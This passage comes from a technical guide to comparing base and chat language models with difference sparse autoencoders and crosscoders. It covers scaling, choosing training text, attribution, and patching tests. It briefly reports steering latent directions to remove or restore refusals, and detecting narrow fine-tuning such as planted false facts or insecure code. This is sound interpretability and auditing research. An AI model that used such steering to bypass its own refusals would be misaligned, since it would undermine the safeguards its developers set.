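| French stays the same | $5d_F$ | $5d_F$ | 0 |
| "Harmful" grows stronger | $2d_H$ | $6d_H$ | $4d_H$ |
| "Harmful" appears for the first time | 0 | $4d_H$ | $4d_H$ |
| "Harmful" grows weaker | $6d_H$ | $2d_H$ | $-4d_H$ |
| French moves to a new direction $d_F'$ | $5d_F$ | $5d_F'$ | $5(d_F' - d_F)$ |

A strengthened concept and a new one give exactly the same difference. The encoder sees only $\delta$, so no amount of training will teach it to tell them apart. The user can separate them afterwards by going back to the original activations. Latent scaling does this with a regression that Minder and colleagues solve in closed form. For a latent with direction $u$ and values $g_t$, its strength in one model's activations $y_t$ is

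$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t g_t\,(u \cdot y_t)}{\lVert u \rVert^2 \sum_t g_t^2}$$

For the strengthened concept, $\beta$ is $4 \times 2/16 = 0.5$ in the base model and $4 \times 6/16 = 1.5$ in the chat model, so the base-to-chat ratio is one third. For the new concept, the values are 0 and 1, so the ratio is zero. Real ratios are noisier because other concepts overlap with the latent's direction.

The SAE needs a separate latent for a concept that fine-tuning weakened, because latent values cannot be negative. A latent that writes the harmful-request direction $d_H$ cannot produce $-4d_H$, so the SAE has to learn a second one that writes $-d_H$. If fine-tuning strengthened a concept on some texts and weakened it on others, the dictionary should contain two latents with nearly opposite directions. Searching for such pairs before labelling any latents is useful because the texts that activate a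 $-d_H$ latent are all about harmful requests, which makes it easy to mistake a weakened concept for a strengthened one.

Latent scaling gives this latent a $\beta$ of $-1.5$ in the base model and $-0.5$ in the chat model. Minder and colleagues discard the few crosscoder latents whose $\beta$ is negative in the base model because they suspect these are artefacts. Doing the same with a difference SAE would discard the latents for weakened concepts.

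In the last row of the table, the chat model represents French as strongly as before but in a slightly different direction. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the activation difference still has a length of $5\sqrt{0.2}$, about 2.2, on every French token. The SAE may well learn a latent that fires on French text, and a reader would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning changed how strongly the model responds to French.

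Subtraction also misses changes in how later layers use a representation. Suppose both models represent a harmful request at strength 6, but only the chat model's later layers use that representation to produce a refusal. The difference at this layer is zero, and the change appears only after a later layer writes something new into the residual stream. One way to look for it is to train a second difference SAE at a later layer.

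*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps both activations in view and still concentrates on the change. It adds a second loss term to a crosscoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i \in D} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{chat}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The sum runs only over $D$, the 80% of latents reserved for differences between the models. The encoder receives both activations, so in principle it can distinguish between an existing concept that rises from 2 to 6 and a new concept that appears at 4, even though the difference is 4 in both cases. However, the SAE must also reconstruct both full activations.

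### When the chat model's activations are larger

The cancellation depends on both models using the same scale. If every chat activation in the example is 10% larger, the chat activation becomes $5.5d_F + 6.6d_H$ and

$$\delta = 0.5\,d_F + 4.6\,d_H$$

If the chat model's activations are 10% larger than the base model's, the difference contains a tenth of every concept the models share, such as French. This is a practical concern because the chat version of Gemma 2 2B does have larger activations than the base model.

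A 10% leak can be larger than the real differences between the models. Kumar measured the variance of the difference as a share of the activations' variance in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model fine-tuned to write insecure database code under one condition. At layer 14 of 32, the share was below 1% with either of two fine-tuning methods. A uniform 10% increase in the size of the activations would by itself produce a share of 1%, so the leak at that layer would have been larger than the entire change from fine-tuning.

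The usual correction is to rescale the activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) multiplies each model's activations by a constant so that both models have the same median norm. It does this to give the models equal weight in a crosscoder, but the same step works before subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

The scaling factor has to be one number per model, because rescaling each token separately can make an unchanged concept look suppressed. In the original example, the base activation $(5, 2)$ has length 5.39 and the chat activation $(5, 6)$ has length 7.81. Shrinking the chat activation to the base length gives $(3.45, 4.14)$, and the difference becomes $(-1.55, 2.14)$. French now appears to have been suppressed, although only the other concept grew.

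A single factor can make the same mistake more mildly if chat activations are longer because they contain more. Regression avoids this when the additions are unrelated to what was there before. With $\tilde{x}$ for an activation minus its model's average,

$$a = \frac{\sum_t \tilde{x}_t^{\text{base}} \cdot \tilde{x}_t^{\text{chat}}}{\sum_t \lVert \tilde{x}_t^{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \delta_t = x_t^{\text{chat}} - a\,x_t^{\text{base}}$$

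If the regression and the ratio of median norms give similar values, the choice between them hardly matters. If they don't, it is worth training an SAE on each version and checking which latents appear in both.

A general increase in activation size can be removed from the differences even if fine-tuning caused it. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, which removes most of the effect of a uniform increase. No information is lost if the scaling factor is reported separately, and removing the increase keeps the dictionary from filling up with faint copies of ordinary concepts.

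### Shifts that affect every token

Fine-tuning can also add the same vector $c$ to every activation. If it made the model more formal everywhere, every difference might contain $3d_T$, where $d_T$ represents a formal tone. The decoder bias $b$ can reproduce this constant vector because it is always on, and it does not count towards $k$. The SAE then needs no latent for formality, so a user who reads only the latents will miss a change that is present at every token.

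The bias therefore needs reading too, along with the average difference:

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \delta_t \approx b + \sum_i \bar{g}_i\,u_i$$

The two differ slightly because part of a constant shift can end up in latents that fire on nearly every token, so $\bar{\delta}$ is safer to examine.

There is good evidence that the average difference can be informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. When they added these averages to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

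Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. The average activation difference between a base model and a typical chat model should therefore be fairly uninformative, and a readable one would be a reason to suspect narrow training. In five cases on two models, the team also compared the original base model with a chat model that had later received narrow fine-tuning. They could still detect the subject of the narrow training, although the difference also included the effects of all the chat training.

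There are two simple ways to interpret the average activation difference. One is to pass it through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which gives the tokens it promotes. The other is steering, which means adding it to the model's activations and seeing how the output changes. Steering needs a control because adding almost any large vector changes what a model writes. Random vectors are too weak a control because the later layers may ignore them. For a related test, the same team used the difference between two of the base model's activations, taken at random positions in chat text, because such a vector probably lies in directions the model uses.

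A single bias cannot represent a shift that varies with position. In these experiments, later positions generally carried less information than the first few, so it makes sense to compute the average for each early position as well as for the whole text.

The cleanest approach is to subtract $\bar{\delta}$, train the SAE on the remainder and study $\bar{\delta}$ separately. Subtracting it may also help training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with the same architecture on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. The worst cases were models in which some dimensions had a large average and varied little between tokens, a pattern that a constant shift would also produce. However, those experiments used ordinary activations, and SAEs could be trained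 on every language model tested without dead latents, so it is a guess that subtracting $\bar{\delta}$ would help when training on differences.

### Which text to use

The text used to collect activation differences limits which changes the SAE can find, just as it does when ranking latents. Web text shows how fine-tuning changed the way the model processes text in general, while conversations contain more requests the model should refuse and more questions about the model itself.

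An equal mix of web text and chat conversations is a sensible default for training a difference SAE. Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 100 million tokens of each, taking the conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also uses an equal mix, with 100 million tokens in total.

A weakness of LMSYS is that other chatbots wrote the replies. Minder and colleagues point out that this text is out of distribution for Gemma's chat model. At each token the chat model is processing an answer it would not have given, so behaviours that appear only in its own writing may be rare. Adding replies from the chat model fixes this, but requires generating them.

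*Delta-Crosscoder* trains partly on replies from both models. The base model answers half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers the other half, then both models process all the replies. These replies make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Including the base model's replies is a good idea for a difference SAE too, because the chat model would have written something else, and its activations may reflect that.

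Long replies can dilute the training data with tokens on which the base and chat models differ less. On replies by Gemma's chat model, Minder and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of a hybrid that used the base model's activations at layer 13. The KL divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine scored tokens as over the whole reply. Shortening replies, or sampling more heavily from their openings, would give the SAE more of the tokens where the models differ most. It would also hide changes that build up slowly over a long answer, so the training data should still include some full-length replies.

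The amount of text needed depends on the change. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, or fewer than 1,000 updates at a batch size of 256. This was enough to find one planted behaviour that the training examples showed repeatedly. Chat training changes many things at once, and some of these changes are visible on only a few tokens in a million. A more realistic starting point for finding them is 100 million tokens.

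### Template tokens and outliers

The chat model was trained on the template's special tokens throughout fine-tuning, but the base model never learned what they mean. The activation differences at these tokens are therefore partly an artifact, because the tokens are close to noise for the base model.

Leaving out the template tokens would be a mistake, however. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the latents assigned to the chat model alone fired mainly on these tokens. The chat model seems to use their positions to collect information about the request before it answers. Kissane and co-authors had trained a smaller crosscoder on the same models without the template, and only 1.6% of its latents looked specific to the chat model, against 4.3% in the comparable crosscoder with the template. Minder and colleagues think the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both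 be part of the reason.

In Llama 3 models, the embeddings of some template tokens differ greatly between the base and chat versions, so Minder and colleagues replaced those tokens with ordinary text, either a run of newlines or four hash signs. Both models can process this text, so the activation difference is less of an artifact of the mismatched embeddings. But the chat model was not trained on this format and may behave less like it normally does.

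A reasonable compromise is to keep the real template in the text and record which latents fire mostly on it. Training a second SAE with the template positions masked out of the loss would show how many of the other latents depend on those positions. The template stays in the chat model's input, so the model's activations on the surrounding words are normal.

Tokens with extreme norms need a firmer rule. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) trains no difference SAEs, but the same problem arises there. It discards the opening marker and any token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the layer's median, which means a norm more than about 4.5 times the median norm. For a difference SAE, the test should cover both models' activations, since their outliers can differ.

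Applying the same threshold to $\delta$ itself is riskier, because a very large difference might be an ordinary outlier or the clearest example of what fine-tuning did. It is better to list those tokens and read some of them before deciding whether to apply the threshold. A gentler option is to minimise the length of the error instead of its square, as Minder and colleagues do in their BatchTopK loss. A token with 20 times the usual error then counts 20 times as much as a normal one, rather than 400 times.

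### Layer, sparsity and width

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the difference at layer $\ell$ is a running total. If $a^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ adds, then

$$\delta^{(\ell)} = \delta^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \big(a^{(j),\text{chat}} - a^{(j),\text{base}}\big)$$

The difference between the base and chat models' activations tends to grow in later layers, which include more of what fine-tuning changed. In Kumar's experiments, it reached about 5% of the activations' variance by layer 26. The larger difference is a reason to choose a late layer, but late layers are also close to the output, where many directions do little more than promote particular words. Steering also requires enough remaining layers to respond to the intervention.

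Researchers usually train the SAE on a middle layer because they expect representations to be richest there. Nobody has compared difference SAEs for chat training across layers carefully enough to say whether this is right. If there is enough compute for two SAEs, training one at the middle layer and one about three-quarters of the way through the model would be a better use of it than training a wider dictionary at one layer.

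BatchTopK also avoids a problem that an L1 penalty has with the scale of the differences. If the differences shrink by a factor $s$, the squared error shrinks by $s^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $s$, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty more weight relative to the error when differences are small. A $\lambda$ that works well at a late layer could turn off most latents at an early layer with smaller differences. Dividing the differences by their average length before training solves this, and it is worth doing for BatchTopK too, because the learning rate and initial weights also depend on scale.

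Minder and colleagues initialized the encoder and decoder directions with length 1 for Gemma 2 2B, but had to reduce this to 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B to get the crosscoder to converge. For the Llama model, they also started with $k = 1{,}000$ and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, which they recommend to prevent dead latents. Neither technique has a published test on difference SAEs, but both are easy to try if training goes badly.

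The evidence on width suggests starting with a small dictionary. The Gemma difference SAE with 2,304 latents explained 76% of the variance, compared with 82% in the team's main result. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports similar performance with five latents per dimension and with 32. Kumar also found no difference in score between 3,840 and 30,720 latents at layer 18, but this is weak evidence because both SAEs reached the test's maximum score. A wide dictionary might still be useful for studying chat training, where a single broad refusal latent could split into several with different triggers.

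### Requirements and checks

The two activation vectors must have the same number of entries, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. A base model and its chat version normally meet both conditions, unless the developer added tokens to the vocabulary. The models must also derive from the same original model. If they were each trained from scratch, their vectors can have the same number of entries but unrelated directions. An SAE would still fit the differences between those vectors, but the differences would be meaningless. A crosscoder can handle such pairs because it learns separate directions for each model.

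Loading the same model twice is a quick test of the code. Every difference should be zero, apart from small rounding errors if the two runs use different batch sizes or numerical precision. Larger differences point to a bug, such as recording the wrong layer in one of the models.

The next check, on the real pair, is the cosine similarity between the two activations at each token. If most tokens fall far below the 0.9 cut-off that Galichin and colleagues used, the most likely cause is that the two token sequences are misaligned, perhaps because one model received an extra marker at the start. An SAE trained on misaligned tokens will still learn readable latents for ordinary topics, because it is comparing one word with the next.

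#### Explained variance of the difference

The score to report is explained variance on text the SAE did not train on, using the variance formula from the first section with $\delta$ in place of $x$. That formula subtracts the averages. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* leaves them in, and notes that its "explained variance" is really a share of the squared norm. This uncentred measure can be badly misleading for differences. If a constant shift supplies 60% of the squared norm, an SAE whose bias matches the shift but which has no working latents would score 60% on the uncentred measure and zero on the centred one.

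The 82% for Gemma 2 2B is lower than the 91% that the same team got from an SAE trained on the chat model's full activations. Differences are harder to reconstruct, so the lower figure does not mean the difference SAE is worse. Subtraction removes the large, regular part of the activation that is easiest for an SAE to reconstruct, and some of what remains may be noise that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

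A high score can be misleading if one direction dominates the change, as it did in the early layer of Chopra's fine-tuned models. One latent for that direction and another for its opposite could then produce most of the score, while the rest of the dictionary contributes almost nothing. Comparing the SAE with the best reconstruction from one fixed direction, and then from $k$ fixed directions, shows how much the sparse dictionary adds.

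#### Dead latents

A latent counts as dead if it does not fire over a long stretch of text, often several million tokens. A few dead latents are harmless, but if half the dictionary is dead, the SAE is either too wide for the data or poorly trained, and retraining with fewer latents will show which. In experiments with *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these latents still fired, but very rarely, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Lowering $k$ because the differences look simple risks the same problem.

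#### A control pair

BatchTopK selects an average of $k$ latents per token regardless of its input, and people are good at finding themes in lists of examples. A dictionary trained on meaningless differences might therefore look convincing, so the experiment needs a control that applies the same procedure to two models with no meaningful difference.

*Delta-Crosscoder* ran this control with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent outside the shared group scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on the measure of how far a latent belongs to one model, where 0.5 means equally present in both. None of the latents passed the steering test. This control does not carry over directly to a difference SAE, which would have only zeros to reconstruct when the models are identical, whereas a crosscoder still has two full activations.

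The control models therefore have to differ slightly in ways that don't matter. One option is to train the chat model a little further on its own replies to everyday prompts, which should leave its behaviour almost unchanged. A better option, though it takes more compute, is to fine-tune the base model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. The user then trains a difference SAE on the control pair with the same settings and compares both the latents and the average size of the differences with those from the original pair.

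If the real differences are barely larger than the control differences, most of what the SAE learned is probably noise from training. If they are much larger, the remaining test is to have someone label a mix of latents from both dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each came from. If that person finds as many plausible themes in the control latents as in the others, readable examples are not evidence that a latent describes something fine-tuning was meant to change.

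## Finding the difference latents that change behaviour

A difference SAE can have thousands of latents, and a latent with a clear theme may have no effect on what the model writes. The two small projects from 2025 that trained difference SAEs on Gemma 2 2B each found a way to pick out latents that do. One starts from a token where the base and chat models make different predictions about what comes next, and looks for the latent that best accounts for the difference. The other selects the latents most specific to the chat model and measures how much of the chat model's behaviour they reproduce together.

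### Scoring latents by their effect on predictions

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, credit the first method to Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who were working at the same time. It has three steps:

1. Run both models on a reply that the chat model wrote, and choose a token where the KL divergence between their predictions is high.
2. For each latent, calculate how the divergence would change if the user added a small amount of its direction to the base model's activations.
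3. Take the latent that lowers the divergence fastest and steer the base model with it.

The score in step 2 is a derivative, called the latent's attribution to the KL divergence:

$$A_i = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda u_i} \,\|\, p^{\text{chat}}\big)\right|_{\lambda = 0}$$

Here $p^{\text{base}}_{\lambda u_i}$ is the base model's next-token distribution with $\lambda u_i$ added to the chosen layer's output. A negative score means adding a small amount of the latent's direction brings the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's.

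By the chain rule, $A_i$ is the dot product of $u_i$ with the gradient of the divergence at that layer. One backward pass gives the gradient, and scoring each latent then takes only a dot product. Scoring 18,000 latents this way takes far less compute than steering with each of them.

An invented case with only two possible next words shows what the score measures. The base model gives the first word a probability of $p = 0.9$ and the chat model gives it $q = 0.2$, so the KL divergence is 1.15. If a latent lowers the log-odds of the first word by 1 for each unit of $\lambda$, then

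$$A = -p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right] = -0.09 \times 3.58 \approx -0.32$$

If the base model instead gives the first word a probability of 0.99, the two models disagree more than before, with a divergence of 1.54, but $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.01 and the attribution shrinks to $-0.06$. A small push barely moves a confident prediction, even if a large one would reverse it. At a single token, this shrinks every latent's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But when the user adds up scores over many tokens, the tokens where the base model is confident and the chat model disagrees get too little weight.

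The formula also leaves out the latent's own value, so a latent that is inactive at a token can still get the best score there if adding its direction would help. Multiplying $A_i$ by the latent's value $g_i$ fixes this, because the product estimates the effect of adding the latent's actual contribution at that token.

A harder problem is that the push along a latent's direction passes through the base model's later layers. If the chat model's later layers learned to respond to that direction during fine-tuning, the base model's may not respond, and the latent will then score near zero. Computing the gradient in a hybrid model, with base layers up to the chosen point and chat layers after it, would catch these latents.

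#### Whether the derivative predicts real effects

There is good evidence that gradients of this sort are better guides to steering than activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested them on four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They took the derivative of the log-probability of a prompt's correct answer and compared it with the effect of steering with a latent or removing it.

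The derivative closely tracked the effect of small steering steps. For latents whose removal changed the output, it predicted the right direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the latents' activations and the model's outputs was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe probably did worse than chance partly because it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive at the final token.

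One of their examples, chosen after the fact, uses Gemma 2 9B and a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely altered the probability of "Turkish". Removing the one ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations much less.

Guo and colleagues also prove that more data from ordinary prompts would not solve this problem. Those prompts only show how the output varies across the activations they produce, and steering can move an activation in a direction that none of them cover. Two models could produce the same outputs on every observed prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the same steering. This is especially relevant to difference latents, because steering with one is meant to move the base model's activations somewhere they don't normally go.

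These tests used ordinary SAEs on single models, so they support the KL method only indirectly. The derivative is also a local measure. It remained more accurate than the probe at larger steps, but a ranking by derivative still needs checking with real steering. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) also uses attribution, whereas OpenAI's earlier work started by ranking latents by how much their activations changed.

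#### What the steering found

In the first example from the two-week project, the chat model replied to an inappropriate request. It wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Steering the base model with the most negative latent raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence. The base model was also somewhat less likely to comply with the request when it continued from "you" than from the quotation mark.

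Despite the jump to 0.9, steering only halved the divergence, and the steered prediction still differed a good deal from the chat model's. If the chat model had spread its probability over several words, steering may have pushed the base model too far.

For broader behaviours, the team summed each latent's attribution over all the tokens in the chat model's replies to a small set of prompts. One set asked the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive a car. Subtracting the direction of the latent with the most negative total from the chat model's activations removed the roleplay from its replies. Adding the direction made the model accept a strange roleplay request it would otherwise have refused.

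Another set contained only unanswerable questions, such as which religion is best. Steering with the most negative latent for that set made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

### KL dashboards

The usual way to label a latent is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly. The same project added a display that shows what the latent does to predictions, which it calls a KL dashboard. For a given latent, the user collects the high-divergence tokens where that latent has one of the three most negative attributions. At each of them, the dashboard lists the tokens $t$ that the chat model favours most compared with the base model, meaning those with the largest

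$$p^{\text{chat}}(t)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{chat}}(t)}{p^{\text{base}}(t)}$$

Swapping the two models in this expression gives the tokens that the chat model disfavours most. Each value is one term in a KL divergence, so the listed tokens account for most of the difference between the two models' predictions.

The top entry is often not the chat model's most likely word. Suppose the chat model gives "me" a probability of 0.5 and an exclamation mark 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.45 and 0.01. The values are 0.05 for "me" and 0.60 for the exclamation mark, so the exclamation mark comes first on the dashboard. Fine-tuning greatly raised its probability but hardly changed that of "me".

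On one latent's dashboard, "concerns" was the most disfavoured token in three different contexts. The team guessed that the latent makes replies more positive by suppressing this word. They tested this on a reply to a simple greeting, with the reply cut off after it offered to help with any questions. They used a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after that. In 1,000 samples, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time. When the latent's direction was added, this fell to 2%, and the most common continuation became "you have", at 40%.

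This result is useful because researchers tend to think of latents as adding a behaviour, and a list of texts where this latent activates would not have shown that it suppresses a phrase. The result still needs to be compared with how often the chat model itself writes "or concerns" at that point. If the chat model writes it in 15% of samples, steering at this strength exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made.

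The project's findings are preliminary, as the team acknowledge. They show examples that worked but don't report how many latents they tried. They also chose the direction, out of 18,000, that was best for lowering the divergence at a token, which makes it likely that steering with it will lower the divergence at that token. A stronger test would choose the latent on half of the prompts, steer on the other half, and compare the results with those from randomly chosen difference latents added at the same strength.

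### Measuring how specific a latent is to the chat model

Attribution needs a behaviour or a token to start from. Latent scaling, the regression that Minder and colleagues introduced, ranks the whole dictionary without one. It asks how much of a latent's direction each model's activations contain when the latent fires, by choosing the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations $y_t$:

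$$\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta\, g_t u - y_t \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for $\beta$ in the previous section. The user computes it once for each model and takes the ratio:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means only the chat model has the direction, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

For a difference SAE the ratio has a simple interpretation. The formula for $\beta$ is linear in the activations, so subtracting the base coefficient from the chat coefficient gives the coefficient for the difference itself, which is about 1 if the latent fits well. Then

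$$\nu \approx \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{base}} + 1}$$

and $1/\nu$ is the factor by which fine-tuning strengthened the concept. Dumas and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. The lower one keeps concepts that became more than 3.3 times as strong, and the higher one keeps those that became more than 1.7 times as strong. Many latents that pass are therefore not new to the chat model. Concepts that fine-tuning weakened but did not remove have ratios above 1, so both cut-offs exclude them.

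The average activation can distort the ratio. For example, suppose a concept is new in the chat model, with a latent value of 4 and a direction of length 1. If the average activation of both models extends 3 units along that direction, the coefficients become 0.75 and 1.75 instead of 0 and 1. The ratio is then 0.43, so the latent fails the stricter cut-off even though the concept is new. Subtracting one shared average from both models' activations before the regression would avoid this without hiding a constant shift between the models.

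*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looks for side effects of fine-tuning and of making models forget information. Its version of the method handles overlap between latents by subtracting what all the other latents reconstruct, then fitting the latent to the remainder. It also drops the cut-offs and treats the result as a spectrum from weakened to amplified, which suits chat training better than a division into old and new.

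### Why L1 crosscoders find too many chat-specific latents

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling because they doubted crosscoder results. A crosscoder latent looks chat-specific when its base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, but with an L1 penalty this can also happen to latents for concepts that the base model has.

They call the first complete shrinkage. The L1 crosscoder pays a penalty for the length of each model's direction, so it will drop a short direction whose contribution isn't worth the cost. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 and its concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With squared error and a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the base direction's length $r$ minimises

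$$(0.4 - r)^2 + r$$

which is smallest at $r = 0$ for lengths that can't be negative. The chat direction comes out at 4.5. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept has gone into the reconstruction error.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose both models represent the concept with the same unit-length direction and the same activation $\alpha$. One shared latent adds $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$ to the L1 penalty, and two separate latents add $\alpha + \alpha$, which is the same, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent. If the concept is sometimes active in only one model, the split even has an advantage, because two latents can then represent what would otherwise need three.

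BatchTopK removes both incentives. It puts no penalty on the length of a direction, so a weak base direction can stay. It also limits the number of active latents. On a token where both models have the concept, the shared latent counts once toward this limit, while the split pair counts twice.

On Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active latents per token in each case, the two kinds of crosscoder sorted their 73,728 latents very differently by the lengths of the directions:

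| Type of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Minder and colleagues used latent scaling to test whether chat-only latents were specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder were not, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder were. They also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents most skewed towards the chat model, and more of these passed than in the L1 set at every cut-off.

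The L1 crosscoder also showed direct traces of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different text, so not all of them are pure artefacts. Some may show that both models have a concept but use it in different situations. Decoupling would produce the pattern reported in an earlier post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which found that crosscoders tend to find nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, with similar themes.

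The artefacts also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a crosscoder that other researchers trained, so this is one of the better-supported results in the area. Minder and colleagues published it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, while the comparison between crosscoders and difference SAEs appeared in a blog post.

BatchTopK does not remove the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. Training favours a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. A chat-specific concept therefore has to be unusually useful to get a latent, which favours common concepts and leaves out rare ones. Giving each model its own budget produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of latents that passed the scaling test. *Cross-Architecture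 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tries another variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

### Patching latents into the base model's activations

To find out whether a set of latents matters, one can add it to the base model's activations and see whether the chat model's predictions come back. Minder and colleagues designed this test for crosscoders. For a difference SAE and a set $S$ of latents, the patched activation is

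$$x_S = x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} g_i(\delta)\, u_i$$

The chat model's remaining layers process $x_S$, and the user measures the KL divergence $D_S$ between the resulting prediction and the chat model's normal one. With no latents added, the divergence is $D_\varnothing$. The share of the gap that the latents recover is

$$R_S = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_\varnothing}$$

Both ends of this scale use the chat model's later layers, so $R_S$ measures only the part of the difference that passes through the chosen layer. Fine-tuning's changes to those later layers are present even when the score is zero. Recovering 88% of this gap is therefore a smaller achievement than recovering 88% of the gap between the full base and chat models.

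*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares three kinds of dictionary on this test, all using layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

| What is added to the base activation | Difference SAE | Difference SAE with 2,304 latents | Crosscoder | Chat SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with $\nu$ below 0.3 | over 40% | 37% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Latents with $\nu$ below 0.6 | about 60% | 55% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
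| The whole reconstructed difference | 88% | 82% | 60% | – |
| Only the part the reconstruction misses | 30% | – | 60% | – |

The difference SAE did best in every comparison. Its 88% is higher than its explained variance of 82%, which Dumas and colleagues take as a hint that some of what it fails to reconstruct is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. The crosscoder's reconstruction did no better than its error, so someone who reads only its latents may miss as much of what changes behaviour as they find.

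Minder and colleagues found that L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders both recover 59% over full replies, so the L1 artefacts do not explain the crosscoder's weak score. The artefacts affect which latents look specific to the chat model, but have little effect on how much of the change the whole dictionary captures.

#### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The shares of KL divergence recovered by the reconstruction and the error add up to 118% for the difference SAE (88% and 30%) and 120% for the crosscoder. These totals can exceed 100% because KL divergence is not linear in the activation, even though the reconstruction and the error add up exactly to the full difference.

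In the two-word example, the base model gives the first word a probability of 0.9 and the chat model gives it 0.2, a change of 3.58 in the log-odds. If the reconstruction supplies half of that change and the error supplies the other half, either half alone moves the probability to 0.6 and reduces the divergence from the chat model from 1.15 to 0.38. Each half therefore recovers 67% of the gap when applied alone, and the two shares add up to 133%. The total exceeds 100% because the divergence falls steeply at first and flattens out near the chat model's probability, so whichever half is applied first recovers more than the second.

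The total can also be below 100%, for example if each part alone pushes the prediction too far and the two partly cancel. The figures are best used to compare a dictionary's reconstruction with its own error.

Scores for single latents have the same problem. If two latents each supply half of the change, adding either one to the base activation recovers 67%, but removing either one from the full set loses only 33%. Anyone who ranks latents by patching should say whether they added or removed them, and ideally do both.

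#### Where in the reply the gap closes

The results for crosscoders depend heavily on the position in the reply. Minder and colleagues tested 512 conversations with replies from the chat model. Over the first nine scored tokens, the crosscoders' reconstructions recovered 78% of the gap, far more than their errors did. The two were nearly equal only over full replies. The comparison with the difference SAE is worth repeating on the opening tokens, where most of the behavioural difference is, because some of the crosscoder's disadvantage might disappear there.

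A large part of the gap also depends on the chat template. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base activation with the chat activation only at the template tokens, they recovered as much of the gap as they did with the most chat-specific half of the crosscoder latents they tested, or slightly more. Patching difference latents only at the template tokens, and then only at the other tokens, would show whether those same few positions account for the 88%.

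### Whether the test favours difference SAEs

The obvious objection to this comparison is that the test patches in a reconstruction of $x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}$, which is exactly what a difference SAE learns to produce. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct the two activations. Write $e^{\text{chat}}$ and $e^{\text{base}}$ for its errors on them. Its squared error on the difference is

$$\lVert e^{\text{chat}} - e^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \lVert e^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 - 2\, e^{\text{chat}} \cdot e^{\text{base}}$$

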